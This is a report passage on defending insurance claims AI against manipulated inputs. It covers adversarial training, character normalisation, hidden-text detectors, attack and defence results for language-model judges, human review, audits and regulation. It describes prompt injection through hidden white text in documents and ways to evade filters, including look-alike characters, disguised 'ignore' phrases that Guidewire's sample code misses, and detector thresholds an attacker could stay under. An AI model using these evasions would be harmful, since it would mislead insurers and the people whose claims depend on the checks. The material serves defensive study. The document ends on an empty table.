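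Adversarial training worked well on the loan data in the fraud benchmark by Zeng and colleagues. An attack that obeyed the rules between fields cut an undefended neural network's ranking score from 0.308 to 0.105, worse than a random ranking. After the training, the network scored 0.316 under the same attack. The gains were smaller on real card payments (0.412 to 0.453) and simulated ones (0.501 to 0.577). On a fourth dataset, which had no meaningful rules between its fields, the training didn't help. These tests favour the defence, because the training used the same basic attack and the same size of change as the test.

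Spam filtering offers better evidence about unfamiliar attacks. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on attacks left out of its training. Protection carried over almost completely to similar character edits, with a gap of at most 2.3 percentage points. It carried over poorly to look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". The two letters have different codes, so a model can split the word into unfamiliar pieces. A BERT classifier without adversarial training was 99.0% accurate on unaltered messages and at least 94% accurate after several visible edits, such as extra spaces, but only 41.3% accurate after look-alike substitutions.

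An insurer could train its claims classifier on pairs of truthful descriptions of the same burst pipe, giving both the same label. Someone would have to confirm that both descriptions state the same facts, because automatic synonym swaps often change the meaning. A model trained to treat "acute" and "severe" as equivalent would learn to ignore a difference that can decide a claim. Careless adversarial training could therefore make the model worse at reading policies and medical notes.

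Certified defences go further by calculating a limit on how much any combination of word swaps from a list of synonyms could change the output. If the limit is small enough, no such combination can change the label. But the guarantee covers only swaps on the list, and a householder can instead write a completely different account of the pipe. Another limitation is that *S-GBT* tested its method on older types of neural network.

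### Standardising characters and spelling

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before it reaches the model. Software can replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones, delete invisible characters, and correct misspellings. This takes very little computing and targets the look-alike attacks that adversarial training handled worst.

Those attacks also work outside the laboratory. Salman and colleagues confirmed that look-alike and invisible characters remain intact when messages are actually delivered, then sent altered messages to phones running three spam-filtering apps. The apps' accuracy fell from 79% to 90% on ordinary messages to between 40% and 43% on messages with look-alike letters. A plain text box in an insurer's app may well accept such letters.

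Normalisation can also erase legitimate differences. It may alter a customer's name written in Cyrillic, and a spelling corrector may replace an unfamiliar drug name with a more common one. In Raja and Tuwani's medical coding experiment, a corrector that restored "tracheostomy" would probably have undone much of the attack, but only if its vocabulary included medical terms. An insurer should therefore keep the original text next to the corrected version, so that an employee can see what the software changed.

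Defenders can also combine classifiers that break up text in different ways, since a disguise that gets past one may not get past the others. Salman and colleagues found that this worked best when the system flagged a message even if only a minority of the classifiers labelled it spam, but this rule also flagged more legitimate messages. They suggest a stricter rule for flagging traffic such as banking codes, where a false alarm does more harm. Simply averaging different models is less dependable. When Zeng and colleagues tested a combination of three models under attack, it did better than a single neural network on one dataset and far worse on two others.

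### Checking whether the fields agree

Plausibility checks compare the entries on a form with one another. Software can add up the items in the kitchen claim, recalculate a loan instalment, or check that the loss happened after the policy began. These checks take little effort to run and stop impossible records, but a liar can get past them by making the entries consistent. Defences generally prove much weaker when tested against attackers who adapt to them than against fixed attacks, as happened with the lender's instalment formula.

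Zeng and colleagues also tested a check on extreme values, which pulled any number more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. On the loan data, the network's score under attack stayed at 0.105. On the two card-payment datasets with rules between fields, the score was lower with the check than with no defence. The check probably failed to help because the attack moved each number by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so typical values stayed within the limit.

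Checks are harder to satisfy when they use information that the applicant can't see or control. Simonetto and colleagues point out that a credit applicant can alter only some of a model's inputs, while the lender's processing produces others. An applicant who doesn't know about the inputs the lender produces can't plan for them.

A disagreement between fields is usually weak evidence of dishonesty, because people mistype totals and confuse dates. The software can ask the customer to correct the entry, which most honest customers can do in seconds.

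### Layers of protection for claim summaries

Guidewire sells software to property and casualty insurers and publishes advice for engineers who build language-model tools on its platform. Its *Securing a Claim Summarization Agent* calls claim summaries the platform's highest-risk use of such tools, because the model must read demand letters, medical reports and other files from outsiders. It recommends several layers of protection but gives no measurements of how well any of them work.

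The first defence is an instruction in the system message that tells the model to treat everything in a claim document as untrusted data, not to obey any commands it finds there, and to flag them. According to Guidewire's *Securing Agents on the Merlin Platform*, the company's servers add a similar instruction that a document can't switch off. Both defences still depend on the model following these instructions rather than the ones in the document.

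Delimiters are markers that the software puts before and after each document to show the model where the untrusted text begins and ends. The software also removes any copies of the markers from inside the document. Otherwise, a plumber's report could include a false end marker, followed by text that appeared to come from the insurer. Ordinary code can add and remove markers reliably, but it can't make the model treat the text between them as untrusted.

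The guidance also includes sample code that searches documents for five patterns, such as a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions. To catch disguised phrases, the code standardises the text before searching. It handles accented letters correctly but misses both of Guidewire's example disguises. The first replaces the "i" in "ignore" with a dotless "ı", which the standard conversion leaves unchanged and the code then deletes. The second is "i-g-n-o-r-e", which the code splits into six separate letters.

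The same code would flag a heating engineer's quote for "a new system", because one of its patterns includes the words "new system". In the sample, a match only raises a warning and the document still goes to the model, so a false match doesn't block a legitimate quote. But the check also offers little protection against a real attack unless a later step acts on the warning.

Finally, typed inputs restrict what each field can contain. The claim number must have the right format, the document must be one of four types, and its text can't exceed a set length. This keeps commands out of the claim number, but an attacker can still put almost anything in the document's text because that field accepts free text. Guidewire also recommends an approval step before any settlement and typed outputs that name a source for each fact, although that source could be a hidden sentence.

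Guidewire warns that general safety filters tend to block legitimate insurance claims because the claims describe accidents and injuries, so an insurer has to adjust the filters for each line of business.

### Why a list of forbidden phrases misses hidden facts

Suppose a line of white text in the plumber's report states that the pipe burst suddenly on Tuesday. It contains no command or suspicious phrase, and thousands of honest reports contain nearly the same sentence. The statement may be false, but the only evidence of manipulation is that the text is invisible on the page, and the software loses that evidence when it extracts the text and discards its colour.

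Zhang and colleagues tested three general prompt injection detectors on 10,000 real resumes, 100 of which contained hidden text that a person had confirmed. Most hidden text in resumes consists of skills or experience rather than commands.

| Detector | Hidden text found, out of 100 | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% |

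PromptArmor and PromptGuard missed almost all of the hidden text in the resumes. DataSentinel found most of it, but only because it flagged nearly every resume, including more than 9,000 honest ones, so an employee would learn almost nothing from its flags.

### Two ways to find text that people can't see

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that look for concealment instead of suspicious wording. The recruitment company hireEZ now uses both.

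The first, which produced the estimate that about 1% of resumes contain hidden text, starts by measuring each piece of text in a PDF. It flags type smaller than 4 points, and text whose colour is less than 15 units from the background's, measured as a distance in red, green and blue values. It then renders that part of the page and measures how much the brightness varies, since an area with almost no variation probably looks blank. Finally, it flags text if ink covers less than 1.5% of the area. GPT-5 then reads only the flagged passages, to separate manipulation from formatting accidents.

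The second detector makes an image of every page, as a person would see it, and separately extracts all the text from the file. A model that reads both images and text looks for words in the extracted text that are not visible on the page, and judges whether someone hid them on purpose. This could catch tricks that the measurements miss, such as text behind a picture.

Zhang and colleagues compared the detectors on 62,029 resumes and checked samples of the flagged ones by hand. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of hidden text that a detector finds.

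| | Font, colour and ink | Page compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Resumes flagged | 793 | 602 |
| Precision | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Share of known cases found | About 94% | About 77% |
| Average time per resume | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost per resume | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |

The study's samples imply that the two detectors together found about 724 resumes with real hidden text. The first found about 683 of these (94%) and the second about 558 (77%). These shares are upper limits on recall, because they leave out anything that both detectors missed. Measuring recall exactly would require someone to read all 61,151 resumes that neither detector flagged. The study's small manual check couldn't rule out hidden text in 1% of them, which would add about 610 cases and lower the first detector's recall to about 51%.

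Zhang and colleagues checked 100 resumes that both detectors had flagged, and all 100 flags were correct. When only one detector had flagged a resume, roughly half to three-fifths of the flags they checked were correct. The first detector's false alarms included decorative text, fragments of watermarks and unusual headers. The second sometimes flagged visible text as missing from the page, especially in long documents.

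Long documents could be a serious problem when checking claims. About a quarter of the resumes in the collection had no valid result from one or both detectors, mainly because the page comparison timed out. Most of the files that failed were unusually long, such as those of more than 20 pages, and the medical records in an injury claim can easily be longer than that. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time, which would add complexity and possibly require more calls to the model.

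An attacker who knows the thresholds could also evade detection by using type slightly larger than 4 points or a slightly darker grey. Neither detector would flag a false statement in ordinary black type, because the text is visible.

An insurer could remove hidden text instead of deciding who put it there. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes this for research grants. The software reduces each application to the text a person can see, removes invisible characters, and records suspicious content in a report attached to the evaluation. Bicakci accepts that fixed rules can't cover every hiding place and gives no test results. The approach still protects honest builders whose templates leave stray white text, because the text never reaches the model and the insurer doesn't need to accuse anyone.

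### Fifteen attacks and eight defences

The broadest comparison of defences for language models comes from tests of models used as judges to score pieces of writing, a task fairly close to rating the strength of an insurance claim. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences across 13 models. The attacks altered deliberately poor answers, such as bad translations, to get higher scores. An attack succeeded if the score rose by more than any real improvement in the answer could explain.

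The table gives results for the translation task, averaged over six language directions. For defences that reject suspicious text, "honest behaviour kept" is the share of harmless answers they let through. For the other defences, it measures how closely the judge kept to its normal scores.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenisation | Splits words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |
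| Windowed perplexity filter | Rejects text with an improbable passage | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language-model detector | Asks a model whether the text is an attack | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that is improbable overall | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Structured format | Separates instructions from data and removes reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Delimiters | Marks where the answer begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
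| Added warning | Tells the judge to expect manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the task after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |

Without a defence, about 60% of the attacks succeeded (about 66% in the comparison for the structured format). Delimiters and warnings, two of the layers that Guidewire recommends, made no useful difference in this test. The defences that stopped attacks also did a lot of damage. Even the language-model detector, which Li and colleagues consider the best compromise, rejected a third of harmless answers.

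That verdict depends on averaging the two columns, the share of successful attacks and the share of honest behaviour lost. The detector's average is 30.3%, the lowest and therefore best score of the eight. But using no defence would score about 29.9%, because it loses no honest behaviour. For an insurer that receives few attacks, the loss of honest behaviour should count for much more than half of the score, which makes the detector look even worse.

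The hiring audit by Roy, Majumdar and Deb found almost the opposite. Similar measures cut compliance with embedded instructions to below 6%. The choice of models probably explains much of this difference. Many of the judges that Li and colleagues tested were small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, while the hiring audit used large models from 2026. The attacks also differed. An insurer would have to test its own software to know whether either result applies to it.

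The wording of the judge's prompt sometimes mattered more than any added defence. In tests that asked a judge to choose between a good translation and a manipulated poor one, the same attack fooled the small model Mistral-7B 37.5% of the time with one standard prompt and 96.3% with another. Li and colleagues then adjusted the prompt one component at a time and reduced the attack's success rate to 14.2%. Rewriting a prompt takes little work, so it seems worth trying before adding a filter that rejects legitimate documents.

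Models that reason more had no consistent advantage, although more reasoning had helped against hidden text in resumes. Attacks raised GPT-5's scores in 82.8% of cases, but the rise was usually small, averaging about 1.2 points out of 10 after allowing for changes in quality. A small rise could still matter in a claims system where a threshold determines whether an employee sees the file.

Li and colleagues didn't test attackers who know which defence they face, so the success rates could be higher in practice.

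### Teaching a model to notice foreign instructions

Mu and colleagues compared a warning with extra training in their study of resume screening. The warning was a single rule in the prompt to reject any candidate who was trying to cheat. For the training, they inserted an unrelated instruction into each of 10,000 general conversations and taught the model to point it out instead of obeying it. Because the inserted instructions were harmless, the model had to learn to recognise that they were out of place rather than look for malicious wording.

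| Defence | Fall in attack success | Fall in acceptance of candidates who weren't cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10.1 points | 12.5 points |
| Extra training | 15.4 points | 10.4 points |
| Both | 26.3 points | 19.4 points |

Together, the two defences cut acceptance of unaltered resumes from 46.2% to 26.8%, so the model rejected about two in five of the candidates it would otherwise have accepted. Some of them may have been unsuitable, since the 46.2% reflects the model's decisions, not those of human recruiters. But if the defences made a claims system reject the same share of the honest claims it would otherwise approve, they would probably do more harm than the attacks.

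In this comparison, the warning had almost no effect on hidden text claiming that the employer had relaxed its requirements. These attacks succeeded 80.9% of the time without the warning and 80.7% with it. The extra training reduced the success rate to 54.6%, and both defences together reduced it to 41.1%. A model may miss these attacks because the text looks like an update to the rules. An insurer can deal with the equivalent attack more directly by taking policy terms only from its own records, not from uploaded documents.

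### An underwriting system with an internal critic

Some systems use a second model to criticise the first one's work. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested this on 500 business insurance applications from a curated dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted a recommendation, and the same model in a separate role checked the draft for unsupported facts, broken guidelines and contradictions. The drafting model then made one revision before passing the recommendation to a human underwriter. "Adversarial" here refers to the critique of the draft, not to an attack by an applicant.

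| | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the experts' | 92% | 96% |
| Cases with invented details | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky applications wrongly recommended for acceptance | 18 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Model cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

The critic found 87% of the real problems in the drafts, and 12% of the problems it reported weren't real. Avoiding 13 bad risks seems worth an extra five minutes and 26 cents, at least for business insurance, where people used to spend about two hours on each application.

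Roy and Singh ran 15 prompt-injection tests. None succeeded, with or without the critic, so they provide no evidence that the critic protects against an attacker. With only 15 attempts, the true success rate could also be as high as about 18%, since at that rate all 15 would still fail about one time in 20. The paper describes the attempts only as "cleverly crafted submission text", so it is hard to tell how demanding they were.

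A test with contradictory information is more useful. Roy and Singh gave the system 30 applications with inconsistent data, and it detected the problem in 13 cases without the critic and 27 with it. In one, a restaurant stated that it served no alcohol but attached a menu with a full cocktail list. A critic like this could help with manipulated claims when the files disagree, for example if a hidden sentence describes the leak as sudden while the visible report describes years of limescale. It would help much less if the same person had written every document to fit the same story. Hidden text could also mislead both roles, because the same model performs both and reads the same application.

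### How much a flag proves

Detectors with impressive accuracy can still be wrong most of the time when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of documents contain hidden manipulation, as in resumes, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of honest documents. An insurer that checks 10,000 documents would get these results:

| | Manipulated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
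| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About 32% of the flags (95 of 293) are correct. In general, if *π* is the share of documents that are manipulated, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *πd*/(*πd* + (1 − *π*)*a*). To make 90% of its flags correct with the same *π* and *d*, the insurer would need to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

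The first resume detector comes close to that. Its 86.1% precision implies that it wrongly flagged only about 0.18% of honest resumes. That precision may not carry over to claims, where nobody knows how common hidden manipulation is. If one claim document in 1,000 contained it, the same detector would flag about nine manipulated documents and 18 honest ones in every 10,000, so two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. An insurer can therefore learn little about how often its flags would be right from a vendor's precision figure based on resumes or on a test set that is half attacks.

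An insurer that denied every flagged claim in the table would reject 198 claims with honest documents to stop 95 with manipulated ones. Some of the 95 might deserve payment too, because the plumber may have added the hidden text without the householder's knowledge, or the pipe may really have burst. A flag justifies removing the hidden text, asking the plumber about it and comparing the visible report with the other evidence, but it doesn't justify refusing the claim.

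## How should decisions be organised so that one manipulated input does not settle them?

Filters miss some manipulated inputs and flag honest ones, and adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of attack it covers. An insurer can also assume that some attacks on its model will succeed, and design the rest of the process so that the model's output alone can't get a claim paid or refused. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should do this instead of paying for a model that resists attacks.

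### The case against a robust model

A robust model is one that an attacker can't easily subvert. Raff and colleagues point out that robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary cases, and that training one can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy *A*, the robust one has accuracy *A* − *z*, and a share *p* of inputs are attacks. In the paper's formula, every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is equally accurate on attacked and unattacked inputs. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, the two models break even when *z* = *A* × *p*. With 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of cases, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, before counting the cost of training it.

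The result changes if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes, as they might when an honest borrower who receives a loan by mistake may repay it but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs *r* times as much as an ordinary mistake, the formula becomes *z* = *rpA*/(1 − *p* + *rp*). With *r* at 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model is still the better choice if it loses up to 8.7 points of accuracy.

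The argument also assumes that attacks are rare and that cheaper protection exists outside the model. Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks impractical against most companies because anyone with that much access has easier options, such as altering a medical record instead of a scan to get a false cancer diagnosis. But they consider evasion by an attacker with little or no inside knowledge realistic, which a claimant or clinic could attempt. Both assessments are based on the researchers' judgement rather than measurement.

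They also make an exception for banks and financial institutions, where the possible rewards attract constant attacks. They don't mention insurers by name, but an insurer has more in common with a bank than with an average business because it pays strangers based on documents.

Their advice on poisoning suits insurers less well. They recommend cryptographically signing each training record and its label, so that any later change is detectable. But if an insurer has already paid a fraud ring's claim and labelled it honest, the label was wrong before it was signed, and the signature only shows that it hasn't changed since.

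In one of the paper's eight case studies, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have registered people in person and issued each of them a cryptographic key. A photograph that fooled the model would then not have been enough to get an invoice approved.

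### Small payments, large settlements and denials

The argument works fairly well for small automatic payments. Wrongly paying a $600 claim costs about $600 whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary mistake, so a robust model is worthwhile only if attacks are common. However, a successful trick can spread quickly, especially if a repairer puts it in a report template. If attacks rose from 1% to 10% of claims, the acceptable loss of accuracy from using a robust model would rise from 0.95 to 9.5 percentage points.

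An insurer therefore needs to keep estimating how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues recommend thorough checks on a random sample of decisions. If auditors check 300 random payments and find no manipulation, the true rate is probably below 1%, because if the rate were 1%, they would find none only about one time in 20. This estimate covers only manipulation the auditors can recognise.

A successful attack on an $80,000 settlement costs the insurer far more than the average mistake. That favours a robust model, but having a person decide is simpler. If a review costs $60 and always exposes fraud, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.075%. The argument against a robust model therefore applies to these settlements too, as long as the reviewer has evidence other than the model's output.

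The formula is weakest for denials because it counts costs to the company. A wrongful denial costs the householder money but may save the insurer money, so an insurer that counted only its own losses could conclude that it needs no protection. Most wrongful denials probably involve no attacker, and a model that resists manipulation but is less accurate could produce more of them. A rule that software may never refuse a claim doesn't depend on the insurer's estimate of its own costs.

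### A model that extracts facts and rules that decide

An insurer can use a language model to read documents without letting it recommend an outcome. In the kitchen claim, the model would extract the date, cause and cost. Ordinary code would then check that the policy was in force, apply its limits and subtract the excess (the part of a loss the customer pays). Raff and colleagues favour hand-written rules as an extra protection because the person writing a rule can consider how someone might get around it.

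This design produces no recommendation that a hidden instruction to approve the claim could change. However, the rule will still accept "sudden" whether it comes from a true sentence or a hidden false one.

The rules should therefore depend on who supplied each fact. For losses up to $1,000, for example, an insurer could accept the householder's account of the cause, but require confirmation from someone else for larger losses. The record would need to name the original source of each statement, even one that reaches the model through an adjuster's note.

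Guidewire recommends that software check each fact in a model's summary against the insurer's own data before anyone sees the summary. This works for facts the insurer already holds, such as a premium or coverage status, but its data won't show how a pipe failed.

Fixed rules can also be unfair to people whose circumstances the rule-writer didn't anticipate. Code that defines a sudden leak as one lasting less than a day would exclude a leak from a pipe that burst while the family was on holiday. The code should send a claim like this to a person instead of refusing it.

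### Evidence that the claimant doesn't control

One person can produce several documents that agree, so the insurer needs evidence that doesn't come from that person. An employee could call the plumber on a number from a trade register instead of the one printed on the report. If the house has a smart water meter, its readings might show whether water flowed heavily for a few hours or dripped for months.

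Suppose a false account gets past the model 20% of the time and past a separate check 30% of the time. If the two failures are unrelated, it gets past both 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). But if the insurer calls only a plumber who helped invent the claim, the check will always pass, and the false account will still get through 20% of the time.

Outside records can also be wrong or missing. Many honest householders have no smart meter, and a small plumbing business may have closed. An insurer could offer those customers a video inspection or a visit. Debevoise warns insurers not to respond to fake images by denying legitimate claims or significantly slowing them down.

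### What the software may do, and when it must stop

If a model can only read a claim, a hidden instruction to change the bank account for the payment can't take effect. Guidewire's guidance for claim summaries limits access in this way, a principle known as least privilege. Before building a tool for the model, engineers write down who may use it, what data it reads or changes, and how sensitive its results are. The software then checks permission before every use, because permissions can change during a task. Any tool that writes or deletes data needs human approval.

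Guidewire also gives sample code for an approval gate. The model recommends a next step, such as settling the claim, asking for more information or closing it with no action, and estimates how much the insurer may have to pay. If the step is a settlement or the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software saves its work and pauses until a person approves or rejects the step. Otherwise it carries out the step automatically.

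Because every settlement needs approval, a hidden line in the plumber's report can't trigger a payment by itself. But the model supplies both the action and the estimate that the gate checks. If a misleading document causes the model to recommend closing the claim and to give a low estimate, the sample code closes it without a human decision, and the householder receives nothing.

Guidewire's written guidance is stricter than the code. The guidance requires approval for any action that changes a record, can't be reversed, or affects a policyholder who hasn't explicitly requested it. An insurer that copied the code but didn't follow the guidance would protect its own money better than its customers' claims.

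Ordinary code should take the amount from the payment order, not from the model's estimate, and a person should approve every refusal or closure. Each approval should apply to a particular set of documents. In the sample, the software resumes from the saved summary, so the approver may never see new evidence that the householder uploads during the pause.

### Splitting a claim to stay under a threshold

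Suppose a different insurer pays automatically whenever a request is below $1,000. A householder wants $2,700 for damage that never happened.

| What the householder submits | Gate on each request | Gate on the running total |
|---|---|---|
| One claim for $2,700 | Stops | Stops |
| Three claims for $900, for the kitchen, hall and rug | Pays all three | Stops at the second |
| A claim for $950, then requests for $850 and $900 for damage "found later" | Pays all three | Stops at the second |

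The excess makes separate claims less attractive. At $250, three claims bring in $1,950 instead of the $2,450 from a single claim. A householder who understates the first request and adds to it later pays only one excess, and so still receives the full $2,450.

The insurer should add up payments for each policy, address, bank account and business that submits documents. A clinic that adds $40 to each of 500 bills gains $20,000 without any patient's total looking unusual. Honest families sometimes have two losses in a year, and large clinics have large totals for ordinary reasons, so a high total justifies reviewing the claims but not refusing them.

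### How many claims would an insurer have to audit?

Claims just below a review threshold attract fraudsters partly because nobody checks them. With random audits, fraudsters can no longer be certain that these claims will go unchecked. The selection has to be random because if a model chose which claims to audit, a manipulated input could also influence that choice.

Let *G* be what a cheat gains if the insurer does not audit the claim, *F* the penalty after an audit, and *q* the share of claims that the insurer audits. If audits always expose cheating, the expected profit from cheating is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qF*. Cheating loses money on average when *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *F*).

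Suppose the householder has $3,000 of genuine damage and adds $2,000 of false items, and the policy becomes void if the insurer discovers the fraud. The gain is $2,000 and the penalty is the $3,000 an honest claim would have paid. Cheating loses money on average when the insurer audits more than 2,000/5,000 = 40% of claims. With $18,000 of genuine damage, the penalty is $18,000 and the audit rate only has to exceed 2,000/20,000 = 10%.

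By the same calculation, voiding the policy is a weak deterrent to someone whose whole claim is false. That person has no genuine payment to lose, so *F* is zero and the insurer would have to audit every claim. Deterring them requires another penalty, such as prosecution. Debevoise notes that US states often criminalise knowingly false statements to insurers and require insurers to report fraud.

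Audits that miss some frauds have to be more frequent. If audits detect half of the frauds they examine, the required rates double to 80% and 20%. If they detect less than 40%, even auditing every claim won't deter the householder with $3,000 of genuine damage.

A severe penalty makes audits cheaper for the insurer but can hurt honest customers more. The table assumes 10,000 honest claims, a cost of $60 per audit, and a false finding of fraud in 1% of audits.

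| Penalty | Audit rate | Cost of audits | Honest customers penalised | Their total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 40% | $240,000 | 40 | $120,000 |
| $18,000 | 10% | $60,000 | 10 | $180,000 |

The larger penalty saves the insurer $180,000 on audits but costs honest customers $60,000 more in total. Mistakes affect fewer people, but each of them loses six times as much.

These sums show what would deter a householder who knows the audit rate and calculates the expected gain, but few do. Audits also can't deter a householder who doesn't know that the plumber's report contains hidden text. In that case, any penalty should fall on whoever hid it.

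### Do human reviewers correct the model or confirm it?

The usefulness of an approval gate depends on how thorough the review is. Mello and colleagues describe growing concern that the medical reviews required before many health insurance denials are not thorough enough. AI tools that assemble the evidence and write a summary may give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. To cut costs, some insurers may also press reviewers to follow the model's recommendation.

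Insurance staff who work on claims often lack clinical expertise and have very little time, which makes errors harder to detect. Mello and colleagues add that models can learn from the outputs users accept. So a reviewer who wrongly confirms a recommendation may make the same mistake more likely in future.

These reports describe concerns, and no published experiment appears to have measured how often insurance reviewers overturn a model's wrong recommendation. The closest evidence is the MedPerturb study, in which reading a model's summary changed what medical students recommended. The study didn't test insurance decisions or deliberately misleading summaries.

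Claims can receive little individual review even without AI. KFF describes a lawsuit in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without evaluating each patient's medical need. The settlement set up a fund to compensate patients for improper denials.

A reviewer who reads only the model's summary can't correct a manipulation that has already changed it. Suppose a plumber honestly reports that a pipe burst suddenly. A second report shows years of limescale on the visible page but contains the same statement in hidden text. If the model summarises both as "sudden burst", even a careful reviewer has no basis for treating them differently. The reviewer needs an image of the original page, with the statement about the cause marked so it is easy to find.

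Mello and colleagues recommend requiring insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary or a recommendation to deny. This takes longer but lets the reviewer form an independent view. For simpler claims, an insurer could withhold the model's recommendation until the reviewer has seen the documents and recorded a decision.

An insurer can measure how often its reviewers catch wrong recommendations by adding test files with known errors to their normal work. If reviewers correct 30 out of 100, review stops about 30% of that kind of mistake. The test should include both wrong approvals and wrong denials, since a reviewer under pressure to save money may be much better at catching wrong approvals.

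### Tests before release, logs and appeals

Guidewire advises engineers to test a claim summariser on labelled cases before release, including claims with several types of coverage and claims where an adjuster's note contradicts other data. It also suggests scoring summaries once the system is in use, blocking those below about 70% and adding a caveat to those below about 90%. These limits would help catch invented facts, but a summary that repeats a false statement could still score well.

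The prompt-injection section of Guidewire's release checklist covers whether delimiters and warnings are in place but doesn't include an attack to test whether they work. An insurer should also test with split claims, documents with hidden text, and pairs of inputs that differ only in wording. It should run these through the whole process and record whether money moves, a claim closes or a person reviews the file, because a model's recommendation alone doesn't show whether a later check would have stopped a wrong payment. It should repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the text extractor changes.

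Logs let an insurer find out later why a claim went wrong. For each decision, the insurer should keep the original file, the text that reached the model, the versions of the model and prompt, the output, and the rules the code applied. Guidewire also tells engineers to decide how to record each approval, who can replace an absent approver, and what the software does if nobody responds in time. If the software denied a claim after a timeout, the approval gate would not protect the customer.

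Appeals correct some wrongful denials, but a customer who receives an unwarranted payment has no reason to appeal. An insurer that learns of mistakes only from appeals will therefore miss unwarranted payments, which is another reason to audit payments. Mello and colleagues report that few patients appeal denials, partly because they find the explanations hard to understand, so random audits should include denied claims too.

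Whoever reviews an appeal should start from the original documents, because a second reader of the same summary can repeat the first reader's mistake. According to KFF, patients with private health coverage in the US can also ask for an external review by an organisation independent of their plan.

### The rules in December 2026

US states have concentrated on health insurance denials. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws this year on AI in coverage decisions. The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are in force. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah start on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's starts on January 1, 2028. California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland had passed laws earlier. California's law bars AI tools from deciding whether care is medically necessary (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health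 Insurers*, 2024).

Washington's law gives the most detail about human review. According to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), it allows only a licensed professional to deny a prior authorization request on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also report the percentage of their denials made with the help of AI. Utah's law requires independent medical judgement and prohibits relying solely on recommendations from any other source. These duties make a cursory review harder to defend, although a reviewer could still receive the medical history through a model's summary.

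KFF notes that most of these laws cover decisions about medical necessity and may not cover denials made because the policy excludes the treatment. State laws also generally don't apply to plans in which the employer pays for workers' care itself, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Separate federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a health professional to review denials based on medical necessity.

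The householder with the burst pipe has less specific protection. A New Jersey bill would stop insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny home, car and flood claims, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). A broader Florida bill, which would have required qualified people to make any decision to deny or reduce a claim, died in committee on March 13 (Florida Senate, 2026, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*).

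The NAIC model bulletin (2023) covers all these types of insurance. State regulators can adopt it as guidance on how existing insurance law applies to AI, and KFF counted at least 25 states that had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for AI, test and retest their models, keep records, and check the systems they buy. Robustness is among the properties to assess, but the programme's main purpose is to prevent decisions that harm consumers in ways that violate insurance standards, whereas an insurer that overpays a dishonest claimant mainly harms itself, at least at first.

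Regulators are starting to check compliance more closely. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that regulators are making AI governance part of insurers' examinations, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is expanding a pilot programme for evaluating insurers' AI.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act deals with manipulation more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. High-risk systems include those used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. They don't include systems used for car or home insurance, or for a private insurer's decisions on claims, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to the kitchen claim.

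That duty isn't in force yet either. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) moves the start date for these high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system already on the market before the new date has to comply only if it is substantially modified afterwards. An insurer could therefore keep using an older pricing model for years without meeting the robustness duty.

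| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Manipulated inputs | Wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|
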